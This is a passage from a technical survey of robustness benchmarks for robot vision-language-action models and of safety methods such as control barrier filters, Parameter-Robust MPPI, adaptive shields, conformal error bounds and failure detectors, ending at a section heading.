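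Training a network to minimize squared error works poorly when people demonstrate a task in different ways. If half of them reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, the command with the smallest average error would steer the robot into the cup. Several current models, including π0 and π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, avoid this with flow matching. During training, the program mixes a recorded command a with random noise n to get t·n + (1 − t)·a, for some t between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict the direction n − a. In use, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps until a command remains, which may go left or right. It usually produces a short series of commands at once.

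Both versions have a weakness that comes from the recordings. Skilled operators rarely make mistakes, so the data contain few images of a gripper that has just missed a handle. Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability p at each step in familiar situations. After the first mistake the robot is somewhere the recordings never went, and every later command is wrong as well. Over T steps, the expected number of wrong commands is then roughly

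p·T²/2

For p = 0.001 and T = 200, a robot that never recovers from a mistake would issue just under 20 wrong commands on average. If it recovered immediately after each mistake, the average would be p·T, or 0.2. Doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the first number but only doubles the second. Real robots sometimes recover, so they fall between these two cases.

*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the low tolerance of such models for errors in their movements to this compounding of errors. Adding random errors of 2.5% of the permitted range to π0's commands reduced its success rate in simulation from 96% to 52.4%, and at 5% it failed completely.

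### Seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus

LIBERO is a popular set of simulated household tasks, on which many models succeed more than 95% of the time. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed the scenes in seven ways to find out how much of that success would survive:

- They moved the outside camera up to twice as far away, moved it around the scene, or turned it by 2 to 10 degrees.
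- They changed the joint angles from which the arm starts by 0.1 to 0.5, presumably in radians (6 to 29 degrees).
- They changed the colour and direction of the light, the highlights and the shadows.
- They replaced the textures of the room and the table.
- They added blur and other noise to the images.
- They added objects to the scene, or moved the object that the robot had to pick up.
- They had a language model rewrite the instruction.

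The finished benchmark has 10,030 tasks. The table gives success rates, in percent, for six of the ten models in a first round of tests.

| Model | No change | Camera | Starting position | Light | Background | Noise | Layout | Wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 | 26.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 | 81.5 |
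| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 | 73.2 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 | 71.8 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 | 61.0 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 | 63.3 |

UniVLA and π0 do almost equally well in unchanged scenes, but UniVLA does far better from a new starting position, and π0 with noisy images. Their standard LIBERO scores don't show these differences.

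Models seem to do fairly well on reworded instructions partly because they make little use of the instructions. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction, its success rate on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they named a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success dropped almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task. A robot like this may handle any rewording of a familiar request and still fail when its user wants something else.

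Combined changes also reduced success more than their separate effects would predict. If a robot keeps 60% of its successes when the camera moves and 40% when it starts from a new position, independent effects would leave 24% when both change. In 2,000 trials per combination with OpenVLA-OFT, pairs of changes consistently left fewer successes than this calculation predicts. Testing one change at a time therefore overstates how well a robot will work in a home where the furniture and the lamps both move.

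### Newer models on the same tasks

In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran six newer models on the LIBERO-Plus tasks three times each, without training them on the changes. "Industrial" refers to the companies that released some of the models, and the tasks are the same household ones. FastWAM and Cosmos Policy are world-action models, which also learn to predict video of what will happen next.

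| Model | No change | Camera | Starting position | Light | Average of six changes | Separate test of rewording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5 | 96.5 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 96.8 | 85.3 | 71.3 |
| GR00T-N1.7 (Nvidia) | 97.9 | 64.4 | 38.4 | 94.9 | 75.1 | 74.3 |
| FastWAM | 96.6 | 44.7 | 72.0 | 94.2 | 70.7 | 51.2 |
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 (Unitree) | 97.9 | 57.0 | 68.4 | 93.7 | 78.8 | 82.2 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.1 | 40.2 | 55.6 | 94.5 | 73.9 | 75.7 |
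| Cosmos Policy | 97.6 | 72.7 | 52.6 | 98.5 | 80.5 | 70.5 |

Wang and colleagues consider only the first three rows reliable enough for strict comparisons. The most robust model, π0.5, averages 85.31%. The six models together average 58.26% with a changed camera, 60.35% from a new starting position and 95.42% under changed lighting. In unchanged scenes, the models differ by less than two points. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 scores highest in those scenes but ranks fifth when the scenes change.

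Measuring progress since 2025 takes some care because the totals are calculated differently. Fei and colleagues count every task equally, as do Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *RoboSeed*, while the 85.31% gives equal weight to six kinds of change and leaves out wording. The same calculation on results from the finished LIBERO-Plus benchmark gives about 70% for OpenVLA-OFT, the best released model of 2025, and 56% for π0. The ten models of 2025 averaged 26% for the camera and 27% for the starting position, so both scores have more than doubled. Different groups tested different sets of models, but a gain of this size is unlikely to be an artefact.

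Wang and colleagues' 60.35% figure for "robot" changes comes from LIBERO-Plus tasks that change only the robot's starting joint angles. They describe it as the result of changing the robot's appearance or body, but it doesn't measure how well a model would perform with a different arm.

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) has no such category. Its closest tests give the model false readings of the arm's position or disturb its commands. The study applied 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths to seven models, for 13,200 disturbed trials per model. Success rates, which ranged from 79% to 97% without disturbances, fell to between 39.68% and 62.68%. π0.5 again did best, but its 62.68% is an average over a different set of disturbances from its 85.31%, so the lower figure doesn't mean that it got worse.

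The size of the drop is also odd. Compressing the camera images very slightly, to JPEG quality 90, took π0.5 from 97% to 74.5%. Adding one irrelevant object gave 75.5%, but adding five gave 93%. The model scored about 75% under changed brightness, but 96.8% under changed light in the tests by Wang and colleagues. Part of the drop may therefore come from how the disturbed trials were run. Comparing disturbances with each other is probably safer than comparing them with the undisturbed score.

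Delaying the commands by one, three and five steps lowered π0.5's success rate to 72.5%, 63.5% and 35%, and all seven models got worse as the delay grew. The small robot discussed earlier had the same trouble with a hidden delay of 0.1 seconds. Adding an irrelevant clause to the instructions cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to 0.5%, although it had managed 81.5% with the rewritten instructions of LIBERO-Plus. Five of the other six models coped with the clause. So a model that does well on one set of reworded instructions may do poorly on another.

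### Why a moved camera does more harm than a new lamp

A policy that grasps by camera has to convert a place in the image into a place on the table. Suppose the camera is 1 metre from a cup, and during training a cup in the middle of the image was always straight ahead. Then somebody knocks the camera and it turns by 5 degrees. A cup that now appears in the middle of the image is really

1 m × tan 5° ≈ 8.7 cm

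to the side. If the network still connects the middle of the image with the old spot, the gripper closes on air. A dimmer lamp makes the cup darker but leaves it in the same place in the image.

A new starting position for the arm can also make a controller fail. The commands in LIBERO describe small movements relative to the gripper's current position. If the arm starts in the same position in every demonstration, a network can do well in training by learning a fixed series of movements. When the arm starts 10 centimetres further left, the same series ends 10 centimetres too far left. Fei and colleagues found signs of such memorizing. Five of the models they tested performed almost as well when extra objects appeared on the table, but much worse when the object they had to pick up was in a new place.

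Wang and colleagues also explain their results by geometry, though they did not test this explanation separately. The LIBERO-MOR results fit it. The seven models averaged 46% success under a medium camera change, in which the camera moved by at most 3 centimetres and turned by at most 10 degrees, and 65% under a medium change in brightness. For π0.5, strong errors in the reported gripper position lowered success to 31%, while strong errors in the reported joint angles left it at 72.5%.

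A wrist camera moves with the robot's hand, so its view of an object near the gripper stays the same when somebody knocks the outside camera. In the first LIBERO-Plus tests, when the outside camera was changed, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 59.7% of the time with a wrist camera and 16.8% without one. The wrist camera did not help when the starting position changed.

Models can also fail when the geometry stays the same. The most harmful disturbance in LIBERO-MOR was covering part of the image, which hides the object without moving it. Lighting changes also harm some models. The success rate of OpenVLA, which has no wrist camera, fell from 76.5% to 4.4% in different light.

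More varied demonstrations help with some of these changes. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional successful runs in varied scenes. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a changed camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a new starting position.

### Training against the worst disturbance

Guo and colleagues tried to make models more robust by choosing the most harmful disturbances during training. Their method has two parts.

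The first part deals with errors in the commands. For each recorded command a, the program searches for a change δ, no larger than 0.03, that maximizes the network's prediction error. It then trains the network on both a and a + δ. This gives more weight to commands that the network fits badly.

The second part deals with disturbed inputs, such as a rotated image or a garbled instruction. The correct command stays the same, so the network should produce it anyway. At each training step n, the program picks the disturbance i with the highest value of

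r[i] + α·√(log n / n[i])

Here r[i] is how much disturbance i currently increases the training error, n[i] is how often the program has picked it, and α is a constant. The second term makes sure the program occasionally returns to disturbances it has neglected.

Across 17 kinds of disturbance in simulation, the method raised π0's average success rate from 62.6% to 76.6%, with almost no loss in undisturbed scenes. Choosing the input disturbances at random instead gave 61.8%, slightly worse than not using the method. The fairest comparison is with a version that used only the second part of the method and reached 71.7%.

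OpenAI found the opposite with its robot hand, where random disturbances worked better than a network trained to disrupt the hand as much as possible. One possible reason is that RobustVLA keeps its disturbances small and continues to train on the original recordings, so the disturbances cannot make the task impossible.

The gains are very uneven. Success with dead pixels in the image rose from 20.8% to 93.8%, but average success across five kinds of command error rose only from 44.5% to 53.3%. The smaller gain is expected from the argument about compounding errors. The program can alter a recorded command, but it has no recording of what the camera would have shown afterwards, so the network still doesn't learn how to recover. The program had also used many of the test disturbances in training, although success improved a little even with outside forces, which it had not used. None of the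 17 disturbances was a new starting position, and the "camera errors" shifted or rotated a flat image, which is easier to undo than a real change of viewpoint.

### Training with matched camera views

Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied real changes of viewpoint in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*. They reset the simulator to moments from recorded demonstrations and rendered each moment from both the usual camera and a moved one, producing 338,575 pairs of images. Only the camera differs within a pair, so the robot should take the same action for both images.

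Let v₀ and v₁ be the network's predictions for the two images and u the correct answer. Training minimizes

‖v₀ − u‖²/2 + ‖v₁ − u‖²/2 + λ·‖v₁ − v₀‖²

The last term looks redundant, because the first two already pull both predictions towards u. To see what it adds, write m for the mean of the two predictions and d for half their difference. The sum then becomes

‖m − u‖² + (1 + 4λ)·‖d‖²

so the extra term makes disagreement between the views more costly without changing the target. In the actual program, which scales the terms differently, disagreement counts about 2.8 times as much as before.

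They trained versions of π0.5 and tested them on the camera tasks of LIBERO-Plus, with these success rates in percent:

| Training | Usual camera | Changed camera |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual camera only | 91.1 | 16.8 |
| Public recordings with changed cameras | 78.7 | 74.7 |
| Matched pairs without the extra term | 93.6 | 79.8 |
| Matched pairs with the extra term | 94.2 | 87.2 |
| Extra term applied to mismatched pairs | 50.8 | 25.8 |

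The last row shows that the new term helps only if both images come from the same moment. Adding the second view to the training data accounts for 63 points of the gain over the first row, and the new term accounts for only 7.

Huang and colleagues blacked out the wrist camera in all these tests, so their scores can't be ranked against the other groups' scores. In the first row, π0.5 scored 70.6% with a changed outside camera when Wang and colleagues let it use the wrist camera, while a version trained with only the usual outside camera scored 16.8%. Although the two versions were trained separately, much of the model's robustness seems to come from having a second camera that nobody moved. If so, a dirty or broken wrist camera could undo much of the progress since 2025.

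The method requires a simulator or several synchronized cameras during training, but the trained robot needs only one ordinary camera. On a real arm, it also raised success on three tabletop tasks from 53.3% to 74.4% when the external camera was in positions not used in training.

### How many trials a claim of reliability needs

Trials on a real robot are slow, so researchers usually run few of them. Huang and colleagues ran 10 per task and camera position, and their percentages correspond to 48 successes in 90 trials before the change in training and 67 in 90 after it. The 95% confidence intervals for the success rates are about 43% to 63% before the change and 65% to 82% after it. If the trials were independent and the change had no effect, a difference this large would occur in about 0.3% of such experiments. The improvement is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain, and 90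 trials on three tasks and a handful of camera positions can't show how the robot would perform under camera changes in general.

Each task had only 30 trials. If a robot succeeds in 14 of them, its true success rate could be anywhere from roughly 30% to 64%. A robot that succeeds in all 30 could still have a true failure rate of nearly 10%. By the same formula as for the drone's test environments, a robot that fails 9.5% of the time has a 5% chance (0.905^30) of completing 30 independent trials without a failure.

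To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below some small p, a tester needs about 3/p trials without any failure:

| Claim | Trials needed, all successful |
| --- | --- |
| Fails less than 1 time in 10 | about 30 |
| Fails less than 1 time in 100 | about 300 |
| Fails less than 1 time in 1,000 | about 3,000 |

At two minutes per trial, the 3,000 trials in the last row take 100 hours. If the robot fails once, the tester can only claim a failure rate below about 1.6 in 1,000.

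Published results on real robots are far from these numbers. In tests by Guo and colleagues, a Fairino FR5 arm picked up a bowl under four kinds of disturbance. After 100 demonstrations, it succeeded in 95% of trials with their method and 65% with ordinary training. With 10 trials per disturbance, 95% means 38 successes out of 40, which is compatible with a true rate between about 84% and 99%. At a true rate of 95%, a robot that handles 200 bowls a day would fail on about ten of them. The methods' developers reported both this figure and the 74.4% for changed cameras, and they also chose the tasks and disturbances.

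Simulators make it practical to run many trials. Wang and colleagues ran more than 30,000 trials per model on LIBERO-Plus, and repeated runs differed by well under one point for most models. Those runs all used the same 10,030 tasks, so this consistency may not hold in a new kitchen. Wang and colleagues explicitly warn against using the scores to justify letting a robot work unsupervised, because the tests don't consider how hard the robot hits things or whether people are nearby.

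A record of successful trials also loses value when conditions change. Suppose a kitchen robot has completed 3,000 trials without a failure, all with its camera firmly in place. Later the camera gets knocked in 1% of jobs, and the robot then fails 42% of the time, which is the average for a changed camera in the table of newer models. Its overall failure rate is now at least

0.01 × 0.42 = 0.42%

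or four times the limit that the trials seemed to establish. A failure detector might stop the robot in time, but it needs testing under changed conditions too. The tester could include knocked cameras in the trials in proportion to how often they occur. With 3,000 trials that would mean about 30 with a knocked camera, and this robot would fail about 13 of them.

Updating the model raises a similar problem, because the 3,000 trials tested the old weights. Large changes can go unnoticed in ordinary use. For example, Huang and colleagues trained one version of π0.5 with the usual camera alone and another with matched pairs. The two versions differed by only three points when the camera stayed in place, but by 70 points once it moved.

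## Safety layers that must work while the robot's parameters are unknown

Trials alone can rarely show that a robot foundation model almost never fails, so engineers can also try to limit the harm any policy can do by placing a safety filter between the policy and the motors. The filter's designers don't need to understand the policy, but they need to know which states the robot must avoid and how the robot responds to commands. That response depends on parameters such as mass and friction, which are often unknown when the robot starts moving.

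### How a filter changes a command

The designers start with a function h(x) that is zero or positive in every state they consider safe and negative in all others. For a cart rolling towards a wall, h can simply be the distance to the wall. The filter then enforces

h′ ≥ −α·h

where h′ is the rate of change of h and α is a positive number. Far from the wall, h may fall quickly. Close to the wall it may fall only slowly, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all. Under this condition h(t) never drops below h(0)·e^(−αt), so a cart that starts in the safe set stays there. Engineers call h a control barrier function if, in every state where they rely on it, the motors can carry out at least one command that satisfies the condition.

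Among the commands that satisfy it, the filter picks the one closest to what the policy requested:

minimize (u − u_policy)² subject to h′ ≥ −α·h

If the command u directly sets the cart's speed towards the wall, then h′ = −u and the condition becomes u ≤ α·h. With α = 1 per second and the wall 1 metre away, the filter reduces a requested speed of 1.5 metres per second to 1 metre per second and leaves a request for 0.4 unchanged.

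### Braking on a floor with unknown friction

A real cart cannot change its speed at once. At speed v it needs a distance of v²/(2μg) to stop, where μ is the friction coefficient. At 2 metres per second this is about 0.25 metres on a dry floor with μ = 0.8, and 0.68 metres on a wet one with μ = 0.3. The designers therefore subtract the stopping distance from the distance d to the wall:

h = d − v²/(2μg)

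The filter's condition now limits the acceleration a:

a ≤ μg·(α·h/v − 1)

With α = 4 per second, a cart moving at 2 m/s towards a wall 1 metre away may still accelerate at up to 3.8 m/s² if μ is 0.8, but must brake at 1.1 m/s² or more if μ is 0.3.

If the engineers enter a friction coefficient of 0.8 and the floor is wet, the filter brakes too late. With α = 4 per second, it lets the cart continue at 2 metres per second until the wall is about 0.75 metres away. It brakes gently at first, and when it commands full braking, the cart can no longer stop on the wet floor and hits the wall at about 0.5 metres per second. With a much larger α, the cart could keep nearly its full speed until the wall is about 0.25 metres away, and would hit it at about 1.6 metres per second. Until the robot has a better estimate of the friction, the filter has to use the lowest plausible value. This slows the cart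 more than necessary on a dry floor, where it has to be down to 1.2 metres per second at 0.25 metres from the wall, although it could still stop from 2 metres per second.

The cart can learn about friction by braking, but it learns little from gentle braking, just as the walking robots learned little when their feet never slipped. If it brakes at 5 m/s² without skidding, μ must be at least 0.51, and the stopping distance the filter has to allow for falls from 0.68 to 0.4 metres. The cart should do this test well away from the wall, and the result applies only to equally dry floor.

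### Parameter-Robust MPPI

*Parameter-Robust MPPI for Safe Online Learning of Unknown Parameters* (Vahs, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a controller that starts cautiously and takes more direct routes as it learns. It plans its own movements and checks each plan for safety, rather than filtering another policy's commands.

In model predictive path integral control (MPPI), the controller generates several hundred random variations of its current plan at every step, simulates each one and calculates its cost J, for example the distance from the desired path. It then averages the variations, weighting each in proportion to e^(−J/β) so that lower-cost plans have more influence. The robot carries out the first command of the averaged plan.

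The simulations need values for the unknown parameters θ. Vahs and colleagues represent what the controller knows about them by a set of guesses, called particles. After each movement, the program compares the observed motion with what each particle would have predicted, and shifts the particles. For a single parameter the rule is

θ[i] ← θ[i] + ε · average over j of ( s(θ[j])·k(θ[j], θ[i]) + ∂k(θ[j], θ[i])/∂θ[j] )

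Here ε is the step size and s(θ) is the slope of the logarithm of the probability of θ, given the observations so far. The function k is large when two particles are close together. The first term moves particles towards values that explain the motion well, and the second pushes them apart. Without this repulsion, the particles could bunch together too early and leave out the true value. The program then smooths the particles into a continuous distribution that it can draw new values from.

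### The safety check and conformal prediction

The controller must decide whether a plan is safe when it has only a distribution for θ. It draws about ten values of θ, simulates the plan with each, and records the lowest value of h along each path. Conformal prediction turns these results into a probability.

The method is easiest to see with measured errors. Suppose engineers let a cart brake nine times and record how many centimetres further it rolled than predicted. Sorted by size, the errors are

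0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 3.5, 4, 6 and 9

If the tenth stop happens under the same conditions, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. The chance that it is the largest is therefore one in ten, and the engineers can say with 90% probability that it won't exceed 9 centimetres. In general, with k past errors and a permitted risk δ, the bound is the error at position

r = (k + 1)·(1 − δ), rounded up

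For 80% this gives the eighth error, 6 centimetres. For 95% it gives the tenth error, which doesn't exist, so the engineers would need at least 19 stops. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. But the 90% is an average over all the sets of nine stops that the engineers might have recorded. In about 13% of such sets (0.8^9), the next stop's error has more than a 20% chance of exceeding the largest recorded error.

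With ten simulated paths and a permitted risk of 10%, the rule again selects the worst result, so a plan passes only if all ten paths stay in the safe set. Vahs and colleagues state that the guarantee holds only if the ten values of θ come from its true distribution, which a limited number of particles can only approximate. The published algorithm also uses the same values to choose the plan and to check it, so a plan can pass partly because it happens to suit those values. Finally, the 90% safety guarantee applies to a single plan, while the controller makes 50 plans a second.

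An ordinary MPPI controller can get stuck when all its random variations are unsafe, for example because an obstacle has just appeared. To avoid this, the controller described here improves two plans in parallel. The performance plan minimizes the expected cost, with a large penalty for failing the safety check. The backup plan ignores the task and only maximizes the distance from danger. At each step, the controller also looks for better performance plans among variations of the backup. If the final performance plan passes the check, the robot carries out its first command. Otherwise it follows the backup, which doesn't have to pass any check.

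### Results in simulation and in flight

In the main test, a simulated drone had to follow a circle without crossing height limits. Its mass and moment of inertia differed from the nominal values by up to 50%. Each controller flew three laps in each of 100 simulations, and a simulation counted as a success if the drone never broke a limit.

| Controller | Tracking error | Successes out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
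| MPPI that knows the true parameters | 0.15 | 100 |
| MPPI with the nominal parameters | 0.16 | 10 |
| MPPI that allows for the whole range and never learns | 0.41 | 74 |
| Controller that learns a correction to the model after each lap | 0.38 | 78 |
| Parameter-Robust MPPI with a simpler, bell-shaped belief | 0.24 | 97 |
| Parameter-Robust MPPI | 0.17 | 100 |

The third row shows that allowing for a wide range of masses doesn't always make a robot safer. Vahs and colleagues explain that this controller could not stabilize the drone for such different masses at once, so the drone eventually crashed. On an easier task, balancing a pole on a cart with masses that varied by 10%, the same approach was always safe but had a tracking error of 5.57, compared with 0.59 for the new method.

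Even with 100 successes in 100 attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3%, and chance could explain the difference between this result and the 97 successes in the row above. The backup plan mattered most when the drone discovered height limits only once it was within 40 centimetres of them. In that case, the drone succeeded in 95 of 100 simulations with the backup and 86 without it.

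In the hardware test, a 41-gram Crazyflie drone carried a 23-gram weight on a cable. The cable was 52 centimetres long, but the controller was given only a range of 30 to 90 centimetres. The drone had to fly around a square with three obstacles. It could take shortcuts below one obstacle and above another, but only if the controller had a good estimate of the cable's length. It took the first shortcut after one lap and the second after two. Vahs and colleagues observed no collisions.

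Another version estimated the length but left out the damping of the swinging weight by the air from the propellers. The weight swung less than this model predicted, so the controller overestimated the cable's length. The drone stayed safe but never took the shortcuts. Unmodelled dynamics had caused an error in the parameter estimate, and it was lucky that the error was in the cautious direction. In the full version, the estimated length was somewhat too short, which is dangerous for a drone flying over an obstacle. The true length was still within the spread of the belief, so the safety check could take it into account.

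In all these tests, the parameters were unknown but constant. If someone replaced the cable with a longer one after three laps, the belief would at first be narrow but wrong.

### A planner that counts on future learning

Parameter-Robust MPPI evaluates each plan as if the robot will learn nothing more about its parameters while carrying it out, which makes the planner too cautious. *Planning to Learn* (Srinivasan, Panse and Chou, 2026) presents A-SLS, a planner designed to avoid this. A-SLS uses ranges instead of probabilities, so designers must specify a range that contains each unknown parameter and a limit that no disturbance exceeds. It then searches for a path that is safe for every parameter value and disturbance within those bounds, accounting for how much the ranges are certain to shrink along the way.

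A damaged leg joint shows how it can know this in advance. The torque that reaches the joint is u − θ·q′, where u is the commanded torque, q′ the joint's speed and θ the unknown damping. If the measured torque can be wrong by at most w, one measurement gives θ to within W = w/q′. Suppose θ is known to within ±G beforehand. In this simplified case, the range after the measurement is

(1 − K)·G + K·W, with K = G²/(G² + W²)

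For G = 1.6 and W = 0.4, the range shrinks from ±1.6 to ±0.47. The formula contains only the planned speed and the known limits, so the planner can calculate the new range before the joint moves. A faster movement gives a smaller W and a narrower range, while the range does not shrink if the joint stays at rest.

The planner can also choose informative paths. In one simulation, a drone learned about the wind while flying to a target. When the researchers rewarded it for precise measurements, it flew higher, where there was less disturbance, and its tracking error fell from 2.5 to 0.9 centimetres. The adaptive controllers of the 1980s needed probing signals that could disturb the task, but in this simulation the better measurements also improved tracking.

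The largest test used a simulated four-legged robot with 12 motors and eight joints of unknown damping, which had to walk past an obstacle for 16 seconds. Srinivasan and colleagues report success in 38 of 40 runs, compared with 24 of 40 for a similar planner that didn't learn. The median planning time was 16 milliseconds, half the time available. Srinivasan's team deliberately made the simulated robot deviate from the model by more than the assumed limits, so the mathematical guarantee didn't apply to these runs. The result is still good evidence that the planner tolerates some model error.

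The planner was also tested on a real Crazyflie drone whose thrust was weaker than the planner's initial estimate. The drone lost height at first, then recovered once the estimate settled after about half a second. It reached its goal in all 15 runs.

The proof assumes the parameters stay constant during a plan, and the update rule never widens a range. If a joint is damaged after the planner has narrowed the range for one of its parameters, the true value could end up outside that range.

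### Shields with adjustable proofs

In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) do most of the safety analysis before the robot is switched on. Their shield is a filter that either accepts a policy's command or replaces it with a fallback, such as full braking. The designers prove the shield safe once, using symbols for the unknown values, and the shield fills in better estimates of those values as the robot takes measurements.

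Their main example is a train that must stop before a point e. The train is at position x with speed v, and the shield checks its commands at least every T seconds. If it can brake at a rate B, it may accelerate at a rate A only when

x + v·T + A·T²/2 + (v + A·T)²/(2B) ≤ e

The left side is where the train would come to rest if it accelerated until the next check and then braked. With a check every 0.1 seconds and A = 1 m/s², the cart on the wet floor would travel 0.95 metres before stopping, compared with 0.68 metres if it braked immediately.

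In the adaptive version, a command u produces an acceleration of θ·u + φ, with θ and φ unknown. The shield relies on the weakest braking that is still possible, θ_low·B − φ_high. It improves these two bounds with noisy measurements of the acceleration. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average of n measurements needs a safety margin of

z·σ/√n

where z depends on how much risk the designers accept. At a risk of one in ten million, z is about 5.2. For σ = 0.5 m/s², one measurement then needs a margin of 2.6 m/s² and the average of 100 measurements needs 0.26.

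Each improvement to the bounds uses part of a fixed risk budget. Once the budget is used up, the bounds stay fixed, and the train can safely continue with them. The learning program may choose when to use the budget and how to weight the measurements, but it must do so without access to the measured values. Otherwise it could keep only the favourable measurements.

The framework also allows for quantities that change from place to place, such as the slope of the track. The designers have to state the most each quantity can change per metre, and a measurement made further back then counts for less.

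Feng and colleagues tested shields on simulated trains, a robot looking for a bridge at night, and aircraft avoiding each other. Learning programs with a shield never crashed during training, while those without one crashed between about 94 and 987 times, depending on the task. A shield that never updated its bounds was just as safe but more restrictive. On one train task, the program scored 5.8 with this shield, 9.1 with the adaptive shield and 10.0 with no shield. The simulated worlds satisfied the shields' assumptions, so the absence of crashes mainly confirms that the proofs and the software are correct.

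The three methods ask for different knowledge about the parameters:

| Method | What the designers must know | What they get in return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameter-Robust MPPI (Vahs and colleagues) | A starting distribution, and a belief that stays close to the correct one | Each plan that passes the check is safe with a chosen probability, such as 90% |
| A-SLS (Srinivasan and colleagues) | A range that contains the constant true value, and a limit on every disturbance | The plan is safe in every permitted case |
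| Adaptive shields (Feng and colleagues) | The form of the equations, limits on the unknowns, and the distribution of the measurement noise | The whole run is safe except for a chosen risk, such as one in ten million |

The smallest risk in the table may not be the smallest in practice, because a figure of one in ten million assumes that the noise follows a bell curve even for extremely rare errors. No practical number of measurements could confirm this assumption.

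### When a new controller invalidates the error bound

All three methods need equations in which only some values are unknown. If the equations themselves come from data, engineers can measure how far the model's predictions deviate from the real motion and build a margin r for this error into the filter. For a state x with a single component, the condition becomes

(predicted h′) ≥ −α·h + r·|slope of h|

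To obtain r by conformal prediction, engineers run the robot with its old controller, record the largest model error in each run, and take a value that 90% of runs with that controller will not exceed. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* that this is circular, because putting r in the filter changes how the robot moves. The robot then reaches other states and makes other errors, so the 90% no longer applies.

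They give an example in which the margin itself causes the accident. Let x be a robot's distance from a wall, with starting points spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model is x′ = u, but the real robot obeys

x′ = −(1 + x)·u

so a command that should take it away from the wall brings it closer. While the engineers collect data, the controller always commands u = −0.3. The robot moves away from the wall, and every run is safe. In 90% of two-second runs, the model error stays below 1.34. The engineers now add a filter with r = 1.34 and α = 0.5. The filter raises the command to at least 1.34 − 0.5·x to keep the robot away from the wall, and this drives it into the wall from every starting point. The model error rises to about 2.7, twice the supposed bound. Few engineers would overlook a model with the wrong sign, but the example proves that a bound from perfectly safe runs can produce a controller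 that always fails.

The remedy is to change the controller in small steps and collect new data after each one. Let r be the current margin and q the error bound measured with the current controller. The next margin has to satisfy

r_new ≥ q + κ·|r_new − r|

The last term allows for errors that changing the margin may itself cause, and κ is how strongly the largest model error can react to that change. With r = 1, q = 1.2 and κ = 0.3, the smallest solution is about 1.29, somewhat more than the measured 1.2. With q = 0.8 it is about 0.85, so the margin falls more slowly than the measurements suggest.

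The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The robot's starting states come from the same distribution every time.
- The real motion, the model and the controller all respond to small changes with limited changes, and the engineers know a bound on κ.
- For every margin in question, the robot stays within a bounded region, and a command exists that satisfies the filter.
- κ is below 1 for the simple update formula, and below one third for the proof that the margin settles near a final value.

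The second condition is the hardest to meet. The calculated κ grows exponentially with the length of a run, so it soon becomes too large to be useful. Engineers can estimate κ from data instead, but this adds another source of error. The robot also has to collect its first data with a controller that has no guarantee.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the method in a simulated maze with 17 round obstacles, using 200 runs for each update. They wanted the model error to stay within the bound in at least 90% of runs. It did so in 99.8% of runs with their method, 87.2% when they updated the bound without the extra term, and 66.8% when they measured the bound only once. All three versions still avoided every obstacle, because a large model error is harmless when it pushes the robot away from an obstacle, and the filter assumes that the error always acts in the worst direction. The circularity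 is a gap in the proof, but the maze results don't show that it often leads to collisions.

Retraining the policy behind a filter raises the same problem, because the new policy may take the robot to places where nobody has measured the model error. A filter can also disturb the policy. If the filter stops an arm halfway through a movement, the cameras may show a scene that wasn't in any demonstration, and the policy may respond badly.

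### Failure detectors

For many household failures, nobody can write down a useful h. For example, a robot that is about to spill soup may be at a safe distance from everything. In such cases, engineers can add a failure detector, a program that monitors the policy and raises an alarm when something seems wrong.

Failure detectors infer failure from indirect signals. Some compare the current camera images, or the network's internal response to them, with those from successful runs. Others have the policy generate several commands for the same situation and measure how much they disagree. A third approach uses a separate vision model to judge whether the task is progressing. All these signals can mislead. If somebody has turned the camera by 5 degrees, the commands may agree with one another and still miss the cup. A new tablecloth may make the images differ from those of successful runs without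 affecting the task.

The engineers also have to choose the score above which the detector raises an alarm, and they can do this with conformal prediction. They record the highest score in each of 99 successful runs and set the threshold at the 90th lowest of these values. A new successful run under the same conditions then has at most a 10% chance of causing a false alarm.

This bound doesn't limit how many failures the detector misses, because none of the 99 runs was a failure. Suppose a robot does 1,000 jobs and fails at 50 of them. The bound allows about 95 false alarms among the 950 successes. A detector that catches 45 of the 50 failures can satisfy it, but so can a program that ignores the robot and raises an alarm at random in 10% of jobs, which would miss about 45 failures.

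Engineers need a sample of failures to put an upper bound on how often a detector misses them. If a detector catches all of 30 independent failures, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 10% of failures of that kind. The sample has to resemble the failures that will occur in use, which is difficult when the main worry is a situation nobody has thought of. The alarm also has to come early enough to be useful in a kitchen, because a detector may count as correct in a test even if it responds only after a bowl has tipped.

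### Conflicts that no filter resolves

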